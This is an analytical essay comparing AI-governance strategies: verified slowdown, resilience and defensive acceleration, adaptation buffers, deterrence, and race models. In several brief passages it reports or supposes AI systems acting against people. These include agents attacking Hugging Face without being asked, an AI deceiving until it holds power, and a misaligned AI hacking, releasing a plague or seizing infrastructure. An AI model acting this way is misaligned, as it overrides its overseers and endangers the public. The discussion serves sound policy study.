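The AI Futures Project thinks dismantling the supply chain is plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but warns that a covert project with 100,000 chips would matter more in a world with little computing power. Such a project might be the only one still making progress under a halt, whereas under Plan A it would be competing with powerful AI that everyone can use. The commenter who wants to destroy the factories replies that spies would have a better than 70 percent chance of finding such a project once the factories were gone. The same commenter argues that a covert AI could seize more under Plan A, because the large data centers and robot industry it could take over would not exist under a halt.

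### Algorithms and surveillance

Both proposals fail if someone discovers how to train superhuman AI on modest hardware. One commenter thinks researchers will probably find such a method, and wants governments to stop scientists from sharing advances in machine learning. The AI Futures Project replies that Plan A already includes significant measures to slow algorithmic progress, and that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another participant objects to secrecy because, if Chinese and American officials watched each other's labs while everyone else was shut out, both governments would learn of an efficient method and could use it secretly.

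Officials probably could not slow research enough while leaving it open. One critic imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper on a new dataset that makes its AI subtly smarter. By the time American regulators raise it with Indian regulators, companies elsewhere have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over AI that is only slightly better. The critic expects rules on research to slow algorithmic progress by half at most. If the efficiency of methods would otherwise triple each year, it would still improve by 73 percent a year at half speed, and the covert project with 500,000 chips would need about nine years instead of 14.

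Ramez Naam, a technology writer, objects that Plan A's controls violate at least the spirit of the constitutional protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. He calls the proposals "profoundly authoritarian" despite their intent. Supporters reply that governments would mainly watch large data centers, not ordinary computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published on Astral Codex Ten, reports that the largest successful training run spread across separate locations has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and even that run used advanced AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers.

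This is a good answer for now, but it weakens as algorithms improve. If algorithms became ten times more efficient, 0.5 to 1 percent of the world's devices could train the same model. Eventually a university's computers might be enough, and an agreement could then survive only with much more surveillance. A halt that bans research would need some of that surveillance from the start, because inspectors would have to find out what scientists were working on.

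### Whether governments would agree

Even with perfect inspection, the two governments would still have to decide how much power each should have. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China with access to American algorithms and time to catch up, both of which Washington would refuse to give. An agreement that kept the United States far ahead would look to Beijing like containment. A forum critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, adds that Plan A explains how the two sides would see each other's computing power but not how they would make decisions. Someone would have to decide when to raise the ceiling and whether a disputed model had crossed it.

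Another commenter asks why Xi Jinping and his circle would accept an agreement that made ordinary Chinese people richer but reduced the leaders' own power. Someone replies that without an agreement the leaders would probably lose the race and might lose power altogether, or even be killed. That would persuade them only if they expected superintelligence soon, and the same person admits that they seem to view AI mainly as an important economic and military technology. Mowshowitz accepts that terms acceptable to both governments would be hard to find, but notes that many peace treaties looked impossible until shortly before the parties signed them.

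Evidence of political support has grown over the past year. In July 2026, about 1,337 AI company employees asked the US government to help them pace AI progress, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter. The signatories include senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*.

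The letter shows that many people who build AI would welcome help in slowing down, but they don't control their own companies, let alone China's. The September agreement shows that the two governments can discuss AI dangers, but letting foreign inspectors into data centers would be a much bigger step. Trump opposes slowing down, and even Amodei rejected a pause in November.

Kokotajlo doesn't claim that Plan A is likely. He told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the scenario tests whether the plan would work if governments adopted it. Greenblatt considers the plan unlikely, but thinks that verification and strong transparency would help even if governments carried out only part of it.

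Governments could begin preparing verification equipment now. IFP recommends that CAISI and the AI industry jointly develop verification technology and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data center. If the equipment takes one to two years to prepare, a government that waits for a crisis before starting would have no means of inspection during a one-year takeoff.

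## Resilience spread across many defenders

Pivotal acts, national projects, sabotage and treaties all depend on keeping dangerous AI scarce. Supporters of a resilience strategy doubt that anyone can do this for long. They would rather strengthen many defenders, from software companies to hospitals, so that society can withstand dangerous AI even when almost anyone can use it.

The strategy rests on three assumptions. The first is that leads are small or short-lived, so other developers will soon match the best lab. The second is that takeoff is gradual, which gives defenders time to prepare. The third is that defense is easier than attack, or that people can make it easier. If leads were large and lasting, governments might do better to stop the technology from spreading. If takeoff were sudden, preparation would come too late, and if attack stayed easier than defense, preparation would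 achieve too little. Sullivan and Feldman recommend resilience for similar reasons in their world where copying is easy, superintelligence is possible and China is racing.

### Why restrictions wear out

A government can try to restrict the most advanced AI, or any AI with a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why restricting a fixed ability gets harder every year. Matching any earlier model quickly gets cheaper, even as the cost of building the best one keeps rising. She imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

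*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. It also reports that by 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required.

Safeguards built into models don't solve the problem. Some developers release models without any, small teams can cheaply remove them from a model they have downloaded, and thieves may steal the models companies keep private.

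### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend adaptation, which means reducing the harm from a given AI capability without changing who has it. They divide the path to harm into five steps. A developer creates a capability, it becomes available, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions on AI act on the first two steps, while adaptation helps people avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm or remedy its wider effects.

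Suppose a criminal uses AI to write personalized emails that trick a company's employees into revealing their passwords. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, which is avoidance. It can defend itself by training staff to recognize such emails and limiting who can open sensitive files. It can also store false documents among the real ones, so whatever the criminal steals is less useful to a buyer.

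Bernardi and colleagues apply these stages to cyberterrorism but don't work through a biological attack. The table shows how the stages would apply to one, using measures that other supporters of resilience have proposed.

| Stage | Cyberattack on a power grid | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Detect intruders early, prosecute attackers across borders | Screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials |
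| Defend | Use AI to find and fix flaws, share warnings | Clean indoor air, stockpile masks |
| Remedy | Keep backup power for hospitals, rehearse restarting the grid | Produce vaccines and treatments quickly |

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting, which means identifying a risk, choosing a response, putting it in place and measuring whether it worked. The weak point is speed. Governments, for example, took decades to act on smoking after its dangers became widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues accept that AI may create problems faster than society can respond, and that some of the damage could be permanent.

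### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger argument against restrictions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They want the main defenses outside the AI model because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it will be used for marketing or fraud. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

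They also argue that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If only a few companies could build powerful AI, many products would rely on the same model and share its flaws. Computer worms exploited a similar uniformity in the 2000s, when Microsoft Windows was dominant. A theft or a cheaper training method could also make powerful AI widely available at any time, and defenders who had relied on its scarcity would be unprepared.

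This is a good argument against relying on scarcity alone, but it doesn't show that delay is worthless. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in a follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), where they say that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary restrictions because even its developers can't predict what it will be able to do. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that nonproliferation provides a delay of a few months at most, since open-weight models are only months behind, so the urgent task is to prepare for when that delay ends.

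The follow-up also makes clear that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from misuse. Attackers can use AI without the years of reorganization a company may need. Kapoor and Narayanan's case therefore depends on the offense-defense balance. They cite automated tools that for years have been far better than people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, yet defenders gained most from them, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early internet was less secure, with 15-year-olds bringing down major websites. The precedent is encouraging for a large software company but much less so for a school or a rural hospital with nobody to run the tools.

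Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for security testing at such places and reward experts who report flaws. They think governments have neglected this because it requires new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. A country can build resilience without a deal with Beijing, but it needs competent day-to-day government, which they think the United States often lacks.

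### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that people can change the offense-defense balance by choosing which technologies to develop faster. He calls this d/acc, for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential acceleration. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), his examples include secure chips in phones, air filtering and vaccines that laboratories everywhere can make quickly.

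Buterin's argument is also political. He thinks Switzerland could leave so much power to its cantons partly because its mountains made it easy to defend. Where attack is easy, people need a powerful protector, who may then stay in charge permanently. Better defenses also reduce the need for coercion. For example, a government that can supply a vaccine quickly has less reason to punish people for spreading a disease.

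*d/acc: one year later* (2025) says the most compelling objection came from people who expect AGI within three years and superintelligence three years after that. That schedule would leave too little time to rebuild the world's defenses. The essay proposes two temporary measures in response.

One is legal liability for harm done with AI. He would consider extending it beyond users and AI companies to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, so that everyone with a vulnerable computer has a reason to secure it. This would work better for a bank than for a poor hospital, which may not be able to afford the security or the damages.

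If liability seemed too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received signatures from three international bodies every week. Nobody could authorize one device without authorizing all of them, so governments couldn't quietly exempt their own militaries. This is close to the off switch that Barnett and Scher recommend. It would give a few institutions great power over AI, which is in some tension with decentralization, but it would restrict everyone equally, unlike a national project that restricts only its rivals.

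### Adaptation buffers

Toner calls the time available to defenders the "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability becomes widely available.

Suppose evaluators can foresee a capability three months before the first model has it, and open-weight models have it six months after that. The buffer is then nine months. A six-month effort to fix widely used software would fit within it, but a two-year program to replace hospital computers would not. If evaluators spotted the capability three months sooner and developers delayed open releases by three months, the buffer would grow to 15 months. These figures are illustrative, but Toner recommends both ways of lengthening the buffer.

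A modest lead is therefore useful even if it is far too short to overpower a rival. The relevant lead is the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, currently about four to eight months, not the gap between the United States and China. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the most advanced systems could find and fix flaws before widely available systems can exploit them, but this requires the leading companies to give defenders access first. The strategy thus needs leads that are long enough for defenders to fix flaws but too short for lasting control.

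Many useful measures don't need advanced AI. A government can stockpile protective equipment or plan how to recover from a major cyberattack as soon as it knows what to expect. Toner stresses that she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers her list only as a sketch.

She also warns that a buffer can disappear suddenly, for example if someone discovers a technique that makes publicly available models much better at hacking. If AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she wouldn't "particularly like our chances". A fast takeoff would also make any delay in defense more dangerous.

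### Early access in practice

Anthropic gave defenders a head start of this kind in April 2026, when it launched Project Glasswing. The project let selected organizations use Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in important software before attackers had similar AI. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May 22, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

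Fixing the flaws went much more slowly than finding them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that by the same date Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 of the flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects. Only 97 of those, about 6 percent, had a confirmed fix. Anthropic acknowledged that progress used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them.

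The figure is low partly because the project was less than two months old. It may also leave out fixes that partners made to their own products. But in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the data "fishy" and criticizes Anthropic for withholding the details that outsiders would need to check its claims.

Schneier also denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers could already find many of the same flaws with other models, and defenders gained less of a head start than Anthropic claimed. AISI's tests suggest that Mythos Preview was a real advance in cyber capability, but they measured attacks in test environments, not the search for flaws in everyday software.

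AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability. If that lag holds for Mythos Preview, an equally capable model could become available for anyone to download sometime between August and November 2026. That would give maintainers at most about six months after the May count to deal with the remaining flaws. Even a finished fix may reach users too late, as Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed.

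Anthropic has since extended the project to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. It says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will shift its support from finding flaws toward disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the fixes. This is a sensible response to the May figures. Kapoor and Narayanan still call such programs insufficient, because many schools, hospitals and power companies lack the capacity to defend themselves.

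### Software and biology

Defenders have a great advantage in software because one team can write a fix and copy it to millions of computers at almost no cost. Some biological defenses can also be centralized. Companies that make synthetic DNA can refuse dangerous orders, and a laboratory can share a vaccine design with the world in seconds. But people still have to manufacture and administer the vaccine, and cleaner indoor air requires equipment in every building.

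These demands strengthen Barnett and Scher's objection that biological weapons are easier to make than to stop. An attacker needs one working pathogen, while defenders may have to protect billions of people from a disease they have never seen.

The best reply is that a biological attack has many steps and that some defenses work against almost any airborne disease. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker needs materials, specialized equipment and practical laboratory skill, none of which AI advice can fully replace. Governments can screen DNA orders and control dangerous materials whether or not the attacker uses AI. They can also find out where these controls fail by hiring trusted experts to attempt an attack with AI's help.

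If an attacker got past those controls, cleaner air would slow the disease even before anyone identified it. Buterin compares this to how 19th-century engineers defeated cholera by cleaning water supplies. Balvi, a fund started with a cryptocurrency windfall, has paid for research on air filtering, cheap tests, vaccines and far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that can disinfect the air. Buterin hopes such work will eventually let people everywhere get a vaccine within a month of a pandemic's start.

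Defenders can end an epidemic without preventing every infection. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If cleaner air prevents half of those infections, the epidemic will shrink if masks and staying home prevent more than a third of the rest. If each person would otherwise infect ten others and cleaner air still prevents half of those infections, masks and staying home have to prevent more than 80 percent of the rest. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why cleaner air could make a moderate public response sufficient against some pathogens but might not against one designed to spread easily.

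Buterin imagines a disease in 2042 that could have been five times worse than Covid. Buildings already filter their air, and pocket devices warn people when they detect the virus. The outbreak ends within two months even though only 60 percent of people follow the advice. This fictional example shows what a successful defense might look like, but it isn't evidence that the defense would work.

The reply shows that defense against biological weapons isn't hopeless, but not that defenders can be ready in time. Equipping the world's buildings would take much longer than the few months it takes open-weight models to catch up. Air filters also wouldn't stop a disease that spreads through food or water. Barnett and Scher's objection is therefore strongest for the next few years. The reply gets stronger the earlier governments start, and Toner thinks the buffer for known pathogens has already begun.

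### Resilience against an uncontrolled AI

Buterin suggests that an AI trying to take over might hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another. Good defenses against criminals and terrorists would make all of these harder. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect secure infrastructure to protect people from misaligned AI as well as from human attackers. Hugging Face's use of AI against OpenAI's agents suggests that such defenses can help against today's systems.

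Resilience can also address a slower loss of control, in which institutions hand important decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. Bernardi and colleagues suggest limiting automation in high-stakes work until AI has proved trustworthy, and requiring people to approve certain decisions. Government agencies could also remove AI systems from powerful positions when those systems make harmful decisions, much as antitrust agencies act against companies that harm consumers.

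Resilience doesn't align an AI's goals with those of its developers. A superintelligence might find an attack that nobody had prepared for, and Yudkowsky's argument for a pivotal act assumes it would. Toner says her argument doesn't cover AI takeover, because humanity has long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help determine whether it is. They argue that organizations will make an AI prove itself on less important tasks before trusting it with consequential ones. A deceptive AI could behave well until it had more power, but they see deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against the claim that AIs will have to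 prove themselves first, since nobody had asked the agents to attack the company or decided that they were ready to.

They acknowledge a conflict between preparing for misuse and preparing for superintelligence. Early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection help with both. Releasing open models and making powerful AI widely available could strengthen many defenders, but could also make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously for now and being ready to change course. This advice is difficult to follow with open-weight models because nobody can recall them after release.

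Buterin doubts that many competing superintelligences would keep one another in check for long, as some people hope they would, since the strongest could improve itself and pull ahead. He has seen how much work it takes to keep power dispersed even among people. Ethereum's users needed a coordinated effort to cut the share of its most popular software from above 70 percent to below 45 percent. His long-term hope is that people will merge with AI, starting with direct connections between brains and computers. If superintelligence arrives before that technology is ready, his plan depends much more on the hardware pause.

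## The eight combinations, and those with no acceptable strategy

Two rough values each for lead size, takeoff speed and the offense-defense balance give eight combinations. In the table, a large lead is a year or more and a small one is about a month. A fast takeoff goes from human level to strong superintelligence in less than a year, and a slow one takes several years. The table assumes that the same side, offense or defense, has the advantage in every field, that no AI agreement exists at the start, and that people could learn to control superintelligence with about a year of extra work. The strategy whose premises are furthest from true fails first. The table is derived from the premises of the five strategies and is not a published finding.

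| Lead | Takeoff | Easier side | Strategies whose premises hold | Fails first | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Slow | Defense | National lead; verified slowdown if safety work outlasts the lead | Unilateral intervention | The leader has time for safety work, and rivals can withstand an attack |
| Large | Slow | Offense | Sabotage deterrence, verified slowdown | Resilience | A rival has the motive, means and time to stop the leader, so the leader has reason to bargain |
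| Large | Fast | Defense | National lead | Sabotage deterrence | The leader can protect its project until it is far ahead |
| Large | Fast | Offense | Unilateral intervention, if the leader can control its AI | Resilience | The leader can overpower its rivals and has months to do it |
| Small | Slow | Defense | Resilience, verified slowdown | Unilateral intervention | Nobody gets far ahead, and defenders have years to prepare |
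| Small | Slow | Offense | Verified slowdown; sabotage deterrence if rivals fear losing control of AI | National lead | Governments have years to negotiate but no lead to spend |
| Small | Fast | Defense | Resilience, where defenders can update almost at once | National lead | Slow installation can cancel the defenders' advantage |
| Small | Fast | Offense | None, unless an agreement already exists | Resilience | Every strategy needs more time than anyone has |

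Splitting each factor into two values leaves out the conditions that now look most likely. The American lead over China is about six months, which is neither small nor large by the table's definitions. Forethought's simulation gives about a 40 percent chance that AI research would speed up by three to ten times, roughly the range in which a six-month lead best suits sabotage deterrence. The offense-defense balance can also shift during a takeoff if heavier investment helps attackers at first and defenders later.

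Knowing the regime isn't enough to predict the outcome. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* describes five scenarios based on whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or several dominate. Each scenario has two endings.

### A small lead, a fast takeoff and easy attack

In one ending of the forecast *AI 2027*, the leading company discovers that its best model is misaligned and shuts it down. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives the same company two strong competitors, each one month behind. If the company shut down its model in this scenario, a competitor could overtake it within about a month.

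If research also speeds up tenfold and attack is easier than defense, the leader is ten months of ordinary progress ahead but has one month to use that advantage.

Easy attack helps a leader that wants to shut down its rivals, because it needs a smaller advantage to do so. But a leader that is one month ahead would have to make sure it controls its AI, find every rival project and stop them all within that month. Its rivals would have AI as good as the leader's was a month earlier, and attacking would be easy for them too.

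A national lead would run out even sooner. If a settlement takes two months to negotiate, the country has no time left for safety work.

The threat of sabotage fails to deter the leader because a rival only a month behind lacks either the motive or the time to attack. Fear that the leader will lose control of its AI could give the rival a motive, but it would then have to stop every project, including its own.

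A verified slowdown needs inspection equipment that will probably take one to two years to prepare, which is longer than the takeoff. Resilience fails because attackers win even when defenders have equally recent technology, and most defenders will have older technology.

People often run together three different conclusions about this situation:

- **No single actor has a good strategy.** Neither the leader nor any rival can make the world safe alone.
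- **No strategy works without coordination.** Many actors who each pursue their own interests, as in sabotage deterrence or resilience, can't make it safe either.
- **No strategy works at all.** Even an agreement would fail.

The premises support the claim about single actors and, if attack is easy enough, the claim about coordination. But they don't show that no strategy works, because the slowdown failed only for lack of preparation, and governments could have begun preparing years earlier.

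### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Two well-known works reach similarly bleak conclusions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial inventions, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for more than a decade.

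The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems that involve vital national interests. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

In one of Bostrom's examples, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. An attack that does more damage can threaten civilization even if it is harder to carry out. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities might survive. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions, he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

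A technology can also be a black ball if it gives powerful states a reason to use it destructively. Bostrom calls one such case "safe first strike", in which the side that attacks first survives and the other is destroyed. He thinks a race to superintelligence could create similar incentives. The leader might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and letting a more reckless developer take the lead.

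He doubts that restricting technology or changing people's motives would be enough. A general solution would need two things:

1. **Preventive policing** would let states stop almost any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act.
2. **Global governance** would reliably solve the most serious coordination problems between states, even when some states have strong reasons to refuse or cheat.

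Policing alone wouldn't solve "safe first strike", because the danger comes from the states themselves. To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom imagines AI monitoring everyone through wearable cameras and microphones. At about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world output. He warns that such a system could make a dictatorship much harder to overthrow, and he doesn't judge whether its benefits would outweigh that risk.

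Bostrom's argument supports the claim that uncoordinated strategies fail in a vulnerable world, but he denies that the vulnerable world hypothesis implies doom. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks no one should be confident that it is false. He adds that a single superpower could in principle stabilize the world by force, but that option is unavailable when every lead is small.

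The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. He questions whether attack will become easy enough to have that effect, so his doubt offers little reassurance to anyone who already assumes it will. His warning would still apply, because the institutions that keep people safe could also oppress them.

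### Conjecture's model

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by the AI company Conjecture, is more pessimistic about superpowers. It assumes that no international mechanism prevents dangerous AI development, that access to the best AI mostly determines who has power, and that once AI automates AI research, whoever has the best AI improves it fastest. The leader's advantage can then only grow, so the superpowers race.

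The race has three possible outcomes: one country gains a decisive strategic advantage, people lose control of AI and go extinct or lose power forever, or a country that is behind attacks and starts a major war. War is likely if progress is predictable or easy to observe, because the countries behind can then see that waiting means total defeat.

Countries other than the superpowers have little chance of winning the race or stopping it alone. They could ally with one superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, that superpower would have to win, keep control of its AI and avoid a devastating war. Even then, its allies could do nothing if it later violated their sovereignty.

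*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* has a separate branch for futures in which AI progress plateaus before AI can automate AI research. It finds these futures harder to predict because no single factor would dominate. Weaker AI might still undermine nuclear deterrence, manipulate the public or concentrate power in a few hands.

Much of the model's pessimism comes from its assumption that there is no effective coordination, so it can show what a race might lead to but not whether governments could avoid one. The assumption fits recent politics. In June, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, described the races between companies and between superpowers as barely controlled and saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement. The AI safety channel that the United States and China agreed to in September is far short of such an agreement.

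The claim that the leader's advantage can only grow is also doubtful, because it assumes that rivals can't copy or steal the leader's work or speed up alongside it. Being able to see a rival's progress also doesn't make war inevitable. MAIM's supporters expect this visibility to deter the leader, while Conjecture's prediction of war requires the leader to continue anyway. The leader could easily do so, perhaps because it doubts the threat or expects to withstand the attack.

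### Agreeing before the takeoff

The clearest way out is to reach an agreement well before takeoff. Governments would need to start early, since Bostrom notes that international negotiations can take decades. By the time everyone can see the danger, it may be too late to put safeguards in place.

An agreement also has to last. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that pause AI development and pay for inspections to catch secret progress. They can keep cooperating as long as the inspections needed to deter cheating cost no more than either country gains from the deal.

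In Gan's illustrative example, the follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first it learns a lot from the leader's work, but this help fades as it gets closer. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a cheating follower would need less and less time to catch up. Once it would need less than about seven months, deterring cheating costs more than the deal is worth. This happens after 19 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends cooperation to 32 months, while doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start.

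In Gan's model, an agreement is harder to keep when the two countries are closely matched. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. If the two countries are equally capable, the agreement holds only if a cheater would need a lead of about seven months to win decisively.

Where attack is easy, a much smaller lead might be enough to win. If a one-month lead were enough, the other country would have to discover the cheating and respond within a month. An agreement that stopped growth in computing power as well as AI development would reduce this problem, though better algorithms could still help a cheater. The figures depend on assumed costs and payoffs, so they illustrate the problem but don't predict how long a real agreement would last.

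### When attack is not easy everywhere

Attackers may have the advantage in one field but not in another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, a country with a one-month lead in AI couldn't safely disarm another nuclear power, and its rivals would have less reason to race or attack. But the paper warns that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

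Strong nuclear deterrence would not protect anyone from a terrorist with an engineered disease. To make such an attack harder, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA for everyone, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines. But he warns that targeted measures like this protect against only some dangers.

An advantage for attackers can even be useful if the targets are AI projects, since sabotage that didn't start a war would give governments more time to negotiate. In the worst case, AI makes it easy to attack cities and hospitals but hard to stop the projects that are making AI more powerful.

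### When shared danger makes restraint easier

A country has less reason to race if it expects the race to destroy it along with its rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and at high risk, only restraint is.

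Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until it deploys its AI. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But the weaker firm in their model can keep earning profits, whereas a country with superintelligence might permanently overpower its rivals, so the comparison is less reassuring when attack is easy.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simpler calculation with the same pattern. Each player either always develops AI safely or never does. Two safe players earn 59 points each, but an unsafe player facing a safe one earns about 122 if no disaster follows. Against a safe opponent, unsafe development therefore has the higher expected score unless the chance of disaster is above 51 percent. Two unsafe players earn 68 points each if they avoid disaster,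 while a safe player facing an unsafe one earns only 5.4, so it remains an equilibrium for both to develop unsafely until the chance of disaster reaches 92 percent.

Between 51 and 92 percent, the players face a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman describe, so inspections could help. The calculation may exaggerate the appeal of stopping alone, because a safe player's score doesn't fall when its opponent risks disaster. In reality, a country that stopped developing superintelligence could still be destroyed if its rival lost control.

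Roussel and colleagues find that a small lead makes restraint harder. In their model, near-equal countries race unless they think the harm from losing control would outweigh the benefits of winning. If they do, both can do better by pausing. A smaller reward for winning also makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

One way to shrink that reward would be to limit what the winner's AI can do to others. Forethought discusses how smaller powers could demand that any superintelligence the United States builds must refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become very rich, and other countries would have less to fear. Such a promise might also help to calm a race between the superpowers if China could check it, though checking how a superintelligence will behave could be very hard.

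All of this depends on what leaders believe about the danger, because a danger that threatens both countries won't lead them to cooperate if only one of them believes in it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that some will see a contest they must win to avoid subordination, while others will see ordinary technological competition that needs no special international agreements.

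### What would leave no way out

For there to be no way out of a small lead, a fast takeoff and easy attack, all of these would have to be true:

1. Governments fail to reach an agreement before takeoff, or a cheater can win before the others respond.
2. At least one kind of catastrophic attack is cheap, defenders can't contain it, and governments can't restrict what attackers need.
3. At least one capable developer keeps racing despite the danger, and nobody can stop it in time.
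4. No developer can both make its AI safe and use it to protect everyone else in the time available.

Nobody has shown that all four conditions are true, and governments can still do something about the first, though they may not. Bostrom points out that the superpowers accepted the danger of nuclear war for decades and still achieved only limited disarmament. So the first condition could come true even if every government could see the danger and an agreement was technically possible.

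## What happens when a strategy meets the wrong conditions

A strategy based on a false premise may fail, but it can also make things worse. European governments misjudged the offense-defense balance before both world wars. Before 1914 they thought attack was much easier than defense, so they built up arms and, once war seemed likely, raced to mobilize first. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that if they had understood their own technology, even Germany could have relied on strong defenses, and nobody would have gained by striking first. After the First World War, Britain and France expected defense to keep its advantage and took a relaxed military posture, while Germany worked on ways to break through defenses.

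### When protection looks like a threat

Jervis's article is the classic account of the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Window bars threaten only burglars, but a navy large enough to protect Britain's shipping could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended.

The security dilemma is worse when attack is easier than defense, and when nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. If people can tell them apart, a peaceful state can choose to buy only defensive weapons, and other states get a warning when an aggressor starts buying offensive ones. Jervis calls the combination of easy attack and indistinguishable weapons "doubly dangerous", because even a state that only wants to keep what it has must arm like an aggressor and may have to strike first.

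Frontier AI is hard to classify as offensive or defensive because the same model can find software flaws for people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them. Rivals therefore have to judge a project by what it could do, and a mistaken strategy can provoke them even if the people pursuing it mean no harm.

### Preparing a decisive act during a slow takeoff

A project that prepares to shut down all others hopes to act before a careless rival builds an AI that the rival can't control. The plan assumes that takeoff will soon put the project far enough ahead. As an illustration, suppose the project leads by six months and needs a lead worth 30 months of ordinary progress to succeed. A tenfold speed-up would make its lead worth 60 months, but a twofold speed-up would make it worth only 12, so the project would never get far enough ahead to shut down the others.

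The preparations still do damage, because rivals who learn of them have years to steal the project's models, form alliances against it or attack first. Rivals also have longer to take the extra risks that Critch warns they will take. The project can end up with more dangerous enemies that it has no way to defeat.

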